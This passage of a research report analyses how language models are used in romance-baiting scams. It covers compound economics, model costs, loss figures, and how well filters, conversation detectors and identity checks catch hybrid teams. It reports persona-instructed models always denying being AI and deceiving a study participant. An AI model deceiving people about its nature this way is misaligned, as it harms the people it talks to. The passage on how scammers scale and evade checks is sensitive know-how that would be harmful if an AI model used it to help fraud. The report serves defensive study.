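Of the things people add, live presence has the best evidence. In experiments, people feel closer to a partner they believe is human and are more likely to do what that partner asks. No experiment covered here has measured how much a video call or a stand-in strengthens that belief in a long text relationship. The evidence for that is what operators pay for, such as the gig workers who took calls on the dating apps and the "AI models" whom compounds recruit. Operators may be wasting their money, but several independent groups pay for the same thing, which suggests that it works.

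Insiders say human closers handle the last stage mainly because they can improvise when a target resists, but so far the evidence for this is mostly their word. The debt-collection experiment offers some support, but it compared people only with a scripted machine. In text-based tests, models have done better than people. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an unrestricted model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Arguing about a policy is easier than calming a person who has just failed to withdraw their savings, so insiders could still be right about the last stage.

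The case for human judgement is weakest in choosing whom to pursue. Insiders describe teams deciding which targets are worth more time, but they don't compare those decisions with a model's. The closest measurements again come from debt collection. The Chinese lender's own research suggested that skill in choosing which borrowers to call explained little of the difference between good and bad callers. Choi and colleagues also cite a study in which an algorithm that chose whom to call brought in more repayments than collection officers who chose for themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a lender has years of payment records and a scammer may have only a few evenings of conversation. Even so, operators could probably hand a model the job of sorting targets by wealth and loneliness well before they trust it with the final call.

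## How does automation change the scale and cost?

Automation lowers the cost of conversing with targets, which occupies most of the staff in a scam compound. But a scam earns money only when a target pays and someone launders the payment. How much more it could earn through automation therefore depends on which other resources remain scarce.

### A simple model of a long scam

Six quantities describe a romance-baiting operation over one month:

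| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Conversations started |
| h | Share of conversations that reach the handoff to a closer |
| p | Share of handed-over targets who pay |
| L | Average loss per paying target |
| c | Cost of one conversation before the handoff |
| t | Closer hours needed per handoff |

If the closers work K hours a month between them, they can take on at most K/t targets. Monthly income R is then:

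R = min(N·h, K/t) · p · L

The "min" is the smaller of the number of targets ready for a closer and the number the closers have time for. N is also limited, because a team can only write to people it can reach, from accounts that platforms haven't yet banned. R can't exceed what the launderers can move. Whichever runs out first (targets, accounts, closers or cash-out capacity) caps the whole operation.

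This example uses a division like the one in Myanmar, with about 260 people on chat and 40 doing everything else, but the other numbers are invented. If the chat workers start 25,000 conversations a month and 1% reach the handoff, the closers receive 250 targets. Ten closers working 250 hours a month each have 2,500 hours, enough for exactly 250 targets at ten hours apiece. If 40% of those targets pay an average of $10,000, the division takes in $1 million a month.

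Now suppose a model doubles the number of conversations. The team has 500 targets ready for a closer, but the closers can still handle only 250, so income stays at $1 million unless the team gets better at choosing. If it could pick the more promising half and raise the paying share from 40% to 55%, income would rise to $1.375 million. Even perfect selection of people who will pay could only multiply income by 2.5, since p can't exceed 100%. (Picking richer targets would raise L as well, and L has no such ceiling.)

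Even if automation made conversation free, the syndicate would save relatively little. If each chat worker costs $10 a day to keep, which is also a guess, 260 of them cost $78,000 a month, or $3.12 per conversation. That is under 8% of income, and the syndicate could gain much more from more closers or better screening.

### If every chat worker got another job

Suppose instead that models took over all the chat and the syndicate retrained its chat staff to do the remaining work. The share of staff doing that work would rise from 13% to 100%, so the division could process at most about 7.7 times as many targets (1/0.13).

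Partial automation gains much less. If a model makes each chat worker k times as productive, and managers move staff so that no stage falls behind, throughput rises by a factor of:

1 / (0.13 + 0.87/k)

Doubling productivity in the part of the job that automation speeds up increases total throughput to 1.8 times its original level, a fivefold improvement increases it to 3.3 times, and a tenfold one to 4.6 times. Throughput rises more slowly than productivity because the part that doesn't speed up takes up a growing share of the total time, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

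The ceiling of 7.7 is fairly shaky. It comes from headcount in one division, not hours worked, and if chat workers put in longer shifts than managers, chat could take up more than 87% of the labour. At 95%, the ceiling would be 20. The other 13% includes managers and technical staff, and a division might not need many more of them to handle more targets. If half of the 13% were such overhead, the ceiling would be about 14. The true limit could also be lower than 7.7, because few trafficked workers could become good closers just by being reassigned, and the calculation assumes that targets, accounts and laundering never run short. The number is best taken as a rough limit on what a fixed staff could do, not a forecast.

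### What 2.36 million messages would cost

The dating-app network is the only published case with enough detail to estimate the cost of large-scale automated conversation. Claude sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the relevant comparison is how many people it would have taken to send that many in the same time.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a Russian operation that expected employees to write 200 comments per shift. At that rate, the messages would take 11,800 worker-days to write, or about 840 people working every day for two weeks. Someone who sent one chat message a minute for 12 hours would send 720 a day, which reduces the total to about 3,280 worker-days, or 230 people. The lower figure is probably closer, because chat messages are usually shorter than political comments. Either way, the studio avoided hiring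 a chat staff that would have been at least roughly as large as the Myanmar division's.

Model fees are harder to estimate because Anthropic didn't report how much text Claude processed. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Before each reply, the model has to read its instructions and some of the conversation so far. The estimates below assume 2,000 tokens read and 40 written per message, or 4.8 billion tokens in total, all charged at the price for writing. This overstates the fees somewhat because reading is usually cheaper. The prices are those Musser recorded in 2023 for other companies' models.

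| Model and price per million tokens | All 2.36 million messages | 720 messages (one worker-day) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, $60 | $289,000 | $88 |
| Cohere's largest model, $15 | $72,000 | $22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5, $2 | $9,600 | $2.90 |

Nearly all of the cost of a long relationship comes from processing the earlier conversation again for each reply. At the GPT-4 price, generating the 40-token replies alone would cost under $6,000 of the $289,000 total.

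In interviews that ended in 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access. The table makes this plausible for the better models. A captive worker who costs $10 a day is cheaper than $22 or $88 in fees, and compounds that bill workers for food and lodging may pay even less. But GPT-3.5 would have been cheaper than the worker even in 2023. Either the syndicates thought cheap models weren't good enough, or they counted costs beyond tokens, such as developers, replacements for banned accounts, and targets lost through a model's mistakes.

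Automation is also less likely to save money for a compound that already holds its workers. An extra hour of chat costs it almost nothing, so a manager has little reason to buy tokens. A syndicate planning a new site would have to pay for recruiters, guards and dormitories too, so it might find automation cheaper at the same prices.

The insiders' statement is probably going out of date. Gressel and colleagues noted that API costs were falling, and the dating-app studio bought access through resellers. Anthropic says such resellers often use stolen payment cards and API keys, so the studio may have paid well below the official price. The fees were also easier for the studio to justify than they would be for a compound. At the $15 price, they would have come to $2.89 for each of the 25,000 people who chatted, so the average user would have had to spend only about $3 on coins in two weeks to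 cover them.

The fees make little difference to an investment scam. In the invented division above, 25,000 conversations of the same length would cost $72,000 a month at the $15 price, compared with $78,000 for captive workers, so replacing every chat worker would save $6,000 on an income of $1 million.

### An earlier estimate for propaganda

Musser's 2023 cost estimates for influence operations are useful mainly for seeing what has changed since. From leaked or reported wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. A model's post of about 40 tokens cost $0.0006 to $0.0024 in fees.

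But Musser expected most propagandists to have a person check each post. If a person's own post costs m, checking is a times faster than writing, the model's fee is f and a share u of its posts are usable, then using the model saves money when:

(m/a + f) / u < m

If writing a post by hand costs $0.44 (m), checking is five times faster than writing (a = 5), the model fee is one cent per post and three quarters of posts are usable (u = 0.75), each usable post costs about $0.13, a saving of 70%. Because fees are small next to wages, the model saves money roughly when a > 1/u. Someone who checks five times faster than they write therefore needs at least one usable post in five. Musser didn't know the true speeds, and so drew 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. The average break-even point was 25% usable. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, a model whose output was usable at least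 75% of the time could save more than $3 million.

Musser also tested whether monitoring by model providers could remove this saving. It could if the propagandist had no other model and each post carried about a 10% chance of detection. Below 0.1%, monitoring made almost no difference, because Musser assumed that getting caught would take up only half an hour to two hours of someone's time. If an open-weight model performed 90% as well as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, because the propagandist would switch to the open-weight model.

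Since 2023, models have improved enough that some operators hardly check the output. The Bangladeshi news operation, for example, ran almost unattended. Without a human checker, the cost per post falls from $0.13 to about a cent. Open-weight models are also now good enough that Chinese police teams reportedly preferred them, which makes Musser's pessimism about monitoring look more justified, at least on cost.

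However, the saving was never very large for a state. At $0.44 each, 10 million posts cost $4.4 million to write by hand. Musser pointed out that the model leaves out the cost of maintaining a large network of accounts, which is often higher than the cost of producing the content. This fits what happened later, when operations produced text in bulk but mostly failed to find readers. Lack of accounts and audience limited propagandists far more than lack of content.

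### Why scammers used to write bad emails

Cheap conversation may also change whom scammers target. Many of the old emails about stolen West African riches were so crude that most people found them funny, and the senders openly said they were from Nigeria. This probably helped the scammer, as Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies. According to StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a statistician's explanation of the paper, the largest cost is dealing with people who reply and then drop out without paying. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would have dropped out later and leaves the scammer with the most gullible people.

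Herley treats a scammer's choice of targets as a false-positive problem, where the false positives are people who are pursued but don't pay. If a conversation costs C and a paying target is worth G, the scammer should pursue someone only if their chance of paying is above C/G. For example, if a paying target is worth $10,000 and a conversation costs $50 of someone's time, the scammer should ignore anyone with less than a 1 in 200 chance of paying. If a model cuts the cost to $3, the threshold falls to about 1 in 3,300.

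A model therefore makes it practical for a scammer to write a convincing opening message and talk to sceptics. Bad grammar was useful partly because it repelled sceptics, and a scammer who no longer needs to repel them has no reason to keep it.

The team still needs to protect closers from false positives, though. In the invented division, 2,500 closer hours bring in $1 million, or $400 an hour, so a target who takes up ten hours and then refuses costs the team $4,000 in lost opportunities. When chat gets cheap, screening therefore moves from the opening message into the weeks of conversation, where a model can quietly find out who has money and who is suspicious. Many more people might then spend weeks on an invented relationship and be dropped without being asked for money, and no loss statistic would count them.

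Herley also argues that victims become disproportionately harder to find as they get rarer. In one example, making victims ten times rarer cuts the number found by a factor of a thousand. A scammer can only overcome this by learning to recognise likely victims, but needs many victims to learn from. Automation probably eases this problem, since a team can cheaply collect thousands of failed chats as training material. However, Herley's argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured whether scammers who use models target a wider range of people.

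### Losses are rising, but is AI the reason?

If automation had greatly increased what scams can earn, it might be visible in the loss figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.9 billion in losses that people and businesses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and gives earlier years for comparison:

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
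| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the fastest growth came before scammers could have used it. The totals also show no obvious jump when the tools arrived. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed further without it.

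The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of the 2025 total. The UN estimates that online scam losses in the Asia-Pacific region were between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, describes this as at least a tripling since 2023, but the UN's estimates for the two years cover different areas.

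The FBI has started to label complaints that involve AI. It counted only 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. AI-labelled losses were $19 million out of $929 million for romance and similar confidence scams, and $632 million out of $8.6 billion for investment scams. The FBI takes the gap in investment scams as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is probably right, given how routinely compounds use ChatGPT, but the gap alone can't prove it. The label depends on what victims notice, and they can rarely tell that a model translated the messages. Some labelled complaints may also mention AI without the scammer having used it, for example when AI is the selling point of a fake investment. Even a perfect label would not show how much less money scammers would have taken without AI.

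Changes in the size of losses don't settle the question either. If cheap chat were the main force, the number of victims might rise sharply while the average loss fell. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud fit this pattern. They rose 48% in 2025 while losses rose 25%, so the average loss fell by about 15%, to $117,000. But the FTC found the reverse over a longer period. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes its testimony that reported losses had risen nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people reported losing $100,000 or more. Losses that large depend on closers at least as much as on chat.

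Some of the growth also comes from frauds that involve little conversation. An FTC (2026) consumer alert attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to text messages about unpaid road tolls. A scammer sending these texts needs a bulk texting service and a fake payment page, and doesn't have to win anyone's trust.

The most direct comparison comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518 for other scams, and they received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

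The same testimony gives good reason to doubt that AI makes a scam 4.5 times as profitable. In a similar comparison, scams that bought phishing kits took in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. A phishing kit can't plausibly multiply a scammer's income by 688. More likely, large professional operations buy tools of every kind and small ones don't. AI vendors probably attract the same large operations.

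The comparison group is also contaminated. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, and a compound using the free version of ChatGPT would count as a scam without AI. This would tend to hide a real effect, whereas the difference in size would exaggerate it. The vendors also sell face-swapping software, so the figures don't separate the effect of language models from that of fake video. Burns Koven suggests that AI is making the larger scams more persuasive, but revenue and transfers were both about nine times higher, which points to more payments rather than bigger ones. (One figure is a median and the other an average, so this is only approximate.)

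A better test would follow the same scam teams before and after they adopted a language model, as researchers did with the propaganda site DC Weekly. Without such a test, the loss figures show at most that fraud was growing quickly before language models became useful and has kept growing since.

### Would compounds empty or spread out?

Gressel and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer people in compounds. Models could do the chatting more cheaply, and an operation that runs on software is harder to raid. Judging by the arithmetic above, the second reason may matter more. Captive labour is already so cheap that replacing it saves little, whereas a syndicate can lose its entire workforce in a day to a police raid.

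Whether a syndicate would cut staff or handle more targets depends on what limits its output. If models made chat workers five times as productive and the Myanmar division wanted only to keep its current output, it could manage with about 52 of them plus the other 40 staff. A team of 92 could work from a few rented floors instead of a walled compound. But if the syndicate could find enough targets and launder enough money, it might keep all 300 people and process 3.3 times as many targets.

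So far, syndicates have tended to spread out as they expand. UNODC's acting regional representative told Euronews (2025) that the move into new areas was partly natural growth and partly "a hedging against future risks". The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) reports that in April 2026 police dismantled at least nine centres and arrested at least 276 people, nearly all of them in Dubai. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, reports that syndicates are also selling fraud tools to others. A small group that can rent software, accounts and laundering services has even less need for its own compound.

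Other uses of AI, such as translation and the monitoring software that Di Girolamo examined, instead make captive workers more useful. Workers can also supply a face for a video call or an identity for opening an account. Forced labour could therefore shift towards those jobs without shrinking much.

Chainalysis found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, after adjusting for the season and the long-term trend. Burns Koven uses this as evidence that the scams are based in East and Southeast Asia, but it also suggests that they still need people at work. Tracking the drop may therefore give early warning of automation. If models took over the work, the drop should shrink, though it might not disappear because launderers also take holidays.

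Over the next few years, fraud operations seem most likely to shift to smaller teams in more places, with the big compounds lasting longest where they have local protection. It is much less clear whether fewer people would be held captive in total.

### How bad could it get?

Fraud is already far larger than the reported figures. The FTC has estimated that it cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about 16 times the reported amount, but it is the top of a very uncertain range and covers every kind of fraud. If losses reported to the FBI kept growing at 26% a year, they would double in three years whether or not AI contributed.

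Limited laundering capacity probably prevents a sudden leap beyond that. Chainalysis expects its total for cryptocurrency scams in 2025 to exceed $17 billion. Multiplying this by the 7.7 from the staffing example gives about $131 billion. But Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals of all kinds laundered about $82 billion in cryptocurrency that year, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. Scammers couldn't launder an extra $114 billion unless these channels expanded hugely.

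This limit can rise, however. The Chinese-language networks had almost 1,800 active wallets in 2025, compared with very few several years earlier, and police action has taken only a modest share of the money so far. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* lists $700 million in restrained cryptocurrency, about 4% of one year's estimated scam revenue. The need to launder money is better seen as slowing the growth of fraud than as capping it.

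Frauds based on small payments, like the dating apps, don't depend on closers, but they need a very large number of paying users. At $20 per user, an operation would need 50 million of them to bring in $1 billion. App stores and advertising platforms would have many chances to notice an operation of that size, though 50 operations with a million users each would be harder to spot.

Given these limits, losses could quite plausibly double or triple over several years, but are unlikely to rise tenfold within a year or two. This judgement depends heavily on closers remaining scarce. A closer who uses a model to translate and draft replies may already need fewer hours per target, and halving t doubles the number of targets the same closers can handle. If models could do the closer's whole job, the staffing limit of 7.7 would no longer apply, and growth would depend on how many people scammers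 could reach and how fast they could launder the money.

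## Can message filters and identity checks detect a hybrid team?

Filters that judge one message at a time mostly can't detect a hybrid team, and identity checks show at best that a person is present. Software that follows a whole conversation does much better in tests, because a long scam has to bring up money eventually, whether a person or an AI is typing. But nobody has shown that it can find scams among millions of ordinary chats without flagging far more innocent people than scammers.

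### Filters that judge one message at a time

Companies that build chat products often check each message with a moderation filter, which flags forbidden content such as threats or harassment. In 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Ethical rules barred them from sending real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of the hook and the line, with 30 to 50 turns a day. A dialogue counted as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

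| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue was a false positive, because the flagged message was harmless. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a fond joke about the target's awkwardness as harassment. It flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, probably because they were so long. With about 280 messages in each, wrongly flagging 1 in 1,350 messages would be enough to produce that rate.

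Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they contain urgent threats, which fall into its categories. At the stage Gressel and colleagues tested, a romance-baiting scam consists of compliments, questions about the target's day and made-up memories. These messages break no rules and could appear in a real courtship. No single message reveals that the persona is fake. The division of labour makes detection harder still, because the demand for money comes later, from a closer who may be using another app and no model.

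The dialogues were synthetic, which is a weakness even though three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. Real operators may be clumsier or more explicit, and so easier to flag. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows how much the source of the test data can matter. A small version of Llama Guard 3 separated risky from harmless conversations almost perfectly when they were synthetic, but its score fell to 0.695 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) when they were written by people. Qwen3Guard, a newer open-weight filter, scored 0.997 on the same human-written set. That result is encouraging, but the test covered general risks rather than romance-baiting, and the filters had the full transcript.

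More capable models still struggle with the opening message. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested general-purpose models on scam texts collected from Reddit. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of them, while Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent messages. Every model misjudged "wrong number" texts more often than any other type. Scanning links is a poor substitute. VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 antivirus engines, had analysed 8,944 of the scam links in the collection, and 64% of those had never been flagged by any engine.

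Single-message filters are still worth running because they are cheap and can stop cruder frauds. For instance, the Poipet network also posed as police and demanded fines. Such messages resemble the tax scams that Llama Guard caught.

### Following the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend looking at how a conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows unusually fast and the conversation then turns to money. An early move to another app is another sign. This approach suits hybrid operations because the pattern doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI writes the messages. A team can build intimacy more slowly, but it still has to ask for money.

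*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector of this kind. After the first three messages, a model summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and rates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat is high. The system then uses the summary to decide whether a scam is under way. It can therefore take into account an odd detail from the first week when judging messages in the sixth, without reprocessing the entire chat.

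The detector caught 126 of 128 scams (98.4%) across eight types and flagged 4 of 150 innocent conversations (2.7%). Checking each message in isolation caught only 25% of the scams. The detector also caught all 83 conversations in LoveFraud02, a collection of real romance-fraud chats. It typically flagged them by the sixth message, although half of the chats ran to 469 messages or more.

The LoveFraud02 result is less impressive than it sounds because the collection has no innocent conversations. A detector that flagged every friendly stranger by the sixth message would also score 100%. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) measured how closely the two sides matched each other's language in chats from the same collection, and found that this changed little while the scammer built rapport. Most of the chat in these operations reads like ordinary friendship. One of the two scams that the detector missed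 in the other test was a romance-baiting chat of this kind, which never got as far as an investment or a link.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which innocent chats are in the test. Adnan and colleagues attribute the four remaining false alarms to chats they had written to resemble scams. If all four came from the 15 chats of this kind, the rate was 27% for lookalikes and zero for the other 135 chats. In a separate test on 76 lookalikes, such as genuine wrong-number chats and real requests for help from relatives, the detector flagged five (6.6%). Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in real use, which seems too confident because their own 95% confidence interval reaches 14.5%.

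A warning also has to come before the target pays. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models follow 300 synthetic chats about renting a home, one step at a time. At each step, the model could let the chat continue, advise the user to verify something, warn them, or stop the conversation. In 240 of the chats, the other party eventually asked for something unsafe, such as personal documents and a fee.

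| Model | Stepped in before the unsafe request | False alarms in 60 innocent chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

The best model stepped in 96.3% of the time, but that figure includes advice to verify something as well as outright warnings. Rental fraud is also easier to detect than romance fraud, because a landlord's claims can be checked against a staff directory or an ownership record. The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, whereas a real operator could change approach after noticing that a target had become cautious.

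Judging when the demand for money is close seems to be harder. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Models then had to predict whether the next turn would bring the scam to its final stage, such as a request for payment. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, four general-purpose models scored 63% to 70%. A formula that used only the number of turns so far scored 77.6%, and a small model trained on the data scored 83.4%. With the alarm threshold set at 10% false positives, alerts came between 1.3 and 2 turns ahead on average. All of these conversations were scams, so a false positive was an alert that came too early rather than suspicion of an innocent person. The turns come from victims' summaries, so one turn might cover an hour or several weeks.

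### How many innocent chats would a detector flag?

Suppose a messaging service checks a million chats between people who recently met online, and 1 in 1,000 is a romance-baiting scam (the true share is unknown). With the rates that Adnan and colleagues measured, the detector would catch 984 of the 1,000 scams. It would also flag 2.7% of the 999,000 innocent chats, or about 27,000, so only 3.5% of the flagged chats would be scams. If the false-alarm rate were 6.6%, as it was for lookalikes, the detector would flag about 66,000 innocent chats, and only 1.5% of the flagged chats would be scams.

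The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. Showing a rate that low would take roughly 3,000 innocent chats with no false alarms, many times more than any of these tests used.

How much false flags matter depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only shows a short warning, 27 unnecessary warnings for each scam caught may be reasonable, at least until users learn to ignore them. It would be unacceptable to close 27 innocent accounts for each scammer's account.

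A service that can compare an account's chats could do much better. Operators write to many targets, and most of those chats should trigger the detector. At the 2.7% false-alarm rate, an innocent person with 20 new chats would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more false alarms if errors were independent. The true chance would be higher, because errors would cluster around people who are unusually chatty or flirtatious. Even so, this is probably the most promising use of whole-conversation detection. It would also force attackers to spread their targets over more accounts.

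### Scam warnings on phones

The target's phone is a natural place for a detector because it handles the conversation both before and after it moves to an encrypted app. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) proposed an early design in which a language model on the phone monitors calls and alerts the user to signs of a scam. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, built a chatbot for the messaging app LINE that sorts a chat into one of seven stages of a romance scam, explains the stage and gives advice.

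The largest deployment is Google's Scam Detection for Android phones. *Staying One Step Ahead*, a Google announcement from February 2026, describes an upgrade to the text-message version that is meant to recognise romance-baiting and fake job offers better. The upgrade is for some recent phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The analysis runs on the phone, which protects privacy but limits the size of the model. Adnan and colleagues' main system used a model with 671 billion parameters, far too large for a phone, and the two weakest models in Xu and colleagues' test were the smallest. Google may have trained its model for this task, so these results don't show that it performs badly. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and *Use Scam Detection*, a Google help page, warns that the call version is "not 100% accurate".

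Google's scam detection is poorly suited to romance-baiting. The call version is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. According to Google, the text version checks messages from unknown senders. A target who likes the persona will probably save the number within days, and most of the trust-building conversation takes place on encrypted apps outside Google Messages.

These warnings are therefore most promising in the hook stage. People who have exchanged only a few messages with a stranger have little reason to defend the stranger, and are probably much more willing to accept a warning than they would be two months later. If many targets dropped out at that point, operators would have to contact more people to get the same number into the line stage.

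### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector uses patterns in wording to estimate whether a model wrote a passage. Using one to find scammers assumes that scammers send AI-written text and honest people don't. But text from a hybrid operation often mixes human and AI writing.

Detectors do badly on text that people and models wrote together. *HACo-Det* (2025) tested them on such documents. On types of text it wasn't trained on, the best detector found 58% to 71% of the AI-written words, and 25% to 38% of the words it labelled as AI-written were written by people. The test documents were news articles, academic papers, stories and Wikipedia entries, which give a detector much more to work with than a one-line chat message does. *DAMASHA* (2025) cites earlier research in which detectors had particular trouble with subtle revisions, and light polishing is one of the main things compound workers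 use ChatGPT for.

A sudden change in style might reveal a handoff, but nobody seems to have tested this on scam chats. The style may not change if the closer uses the same model as the junior operator, and an honest person's style can change when they switch from a laptop to a phone.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would provide only weak evidence of fraud, because an honest person dating in a second language may run every message through ChatGPT and a scammer may type everything by hand. Detectors are probably more useful to a platform that can compare thousands of accounts, since it is more suspicious when many supposedly unrelated people write like the same model than when one person does. To avoid this, operators would have to vary or rewrite the text, which would bring back some of the labour they had saved.

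### Questions only a person should be able to answer

The simplest way to test for a bot is to ask whether it is one. Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. In the researchers' week-long WhatsApp experiment, one participant asked the model whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

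Gressel and colleagues suggest setting tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial problems. These tasks stop working as models improve. A hybrid operation can also pass more simply, by having a human operator answer. A correct answer then shows only that a capable person was available at that moment, and that person may not have written any of the earlier messages.

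How much extra work this creates for the attacker depends on how automated the operation is. In a compound, a worker is already handling the chat and loses a few seconds. The dating-app network would have needed to bring in staff. If each of its 25,000 users had asked one such question a week, and each answer took a minute, the studio would have needed about 417 hours of work a week, or roughly ten full-time employees. That would have been a nuisance for a business built on unattended personas, but it probably wouldn't have shut the business down.

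### Phone codes, selfies and video calls

Many platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number. This shows that somebody can receive a message at that number, which is very cheap to arrange. Researchers collected a year of prices from four services that sell throwaway numbers. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that passing the check typically costs less than 30 US cents. The University of Cambridge now tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. The dating-app network had 4,700 personas, and confirming that many accounts at 30 cents each would cost about $1,400.

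Checking faces is a much stronger test. Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) describes a system on the dating app Tinder that has new users take a short video selfie. The software checks that a live person is present, compares the face with the profile photos, and searches for the same face on other accounts. Match Group says that Face Check, together with other safety measures, cut users' exposure to potential bad actors by more than 60%. The company's figure doesn't isolate the effect of Face Check, and "bad actors" include spammers and fully automated profiles, which have no person to take the selfie.

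Face Check still makes a hybrid team's work much harder, because the team can no longer use stolen photographs of models or have one stand-in verify dozens of accounts. However, a person can pass with their own face and then give the account to someone else. The gig workers on the dating apps could have passed without any trickery, and a compound with 260 chat workers has 260 people who could each verify an account. The check also awards a "Photo Verified" badge, which might make targets trust such an account more.

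A live video call shows the target only that someone who resembles the pictures is available to talk. Scam compounds use face-swapping software or stand-ins for these calls, so one successful call is weak evidence that the person on screen also wrote the messages.

Frequent calls at unplanned times would be harder to fake, because they use up people's time. Suppose the 260 chat workers have 30 targets each, and every target insists on a ten-minute call once a week. The calls would take 1,300 hours a week, which would occupy 26 people working 50 hours each. Paying each of them the $7,000 a month that one applicant for such work requested would cost $182,000 a month, more than twice the $78,000 estimated earlier for all the chat workers. Using captive workers with face-swapping software would be far cheaper, though it would take them away from the chats. A persona who is always willing to call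 could still be a fraud.

### Proof-of-personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital token that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes limiting how many each person can get. The aim is to stop one operator from posing as thousands of people while protecting honest users' privacy.

The best-known version is World ID, which verifies people by scanning their irises and comes from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 18 million people had been verified, and that Zoom, Docusign and Tinder had announced support for parts of the system. That is only about 0.2% of the world's population, and according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), the company has struggled to persuade everyday users to sign up. While so few people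 have a credential, lacking one isn't evidence that someone is dishonest.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. *Personhood credentials* warns of "authentication farms", where people secretly lend theirs to help bots pass the checks. World described a similar problem in 2023, when it told The Block that people had been offered incentives to sign up for IDs that then went to someone else's app, and Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covered reports of a black market in iris scans. World changed its sign-up process in response. It also lets people reclaim an ID with another scan, which makes bought IDs less dependable.

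Credentials would be most effective against operations that need many accounts. With a limit of three per person, 4,700 verified personas would require the cooperation of nearly 1,600 people. The Malaysian influence platform, with about 1,000 accounts on X, would have needed more than 300. A romance-baiting team needs far fewer accounts because it can use each one on dozens of targets. A compound of 300 people could hold 900 credentials, since traffickers who can force people to work 16 hours a day can presumably also force them to have an iris scan.

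## What can AI companies see, and which monitoring policies work?

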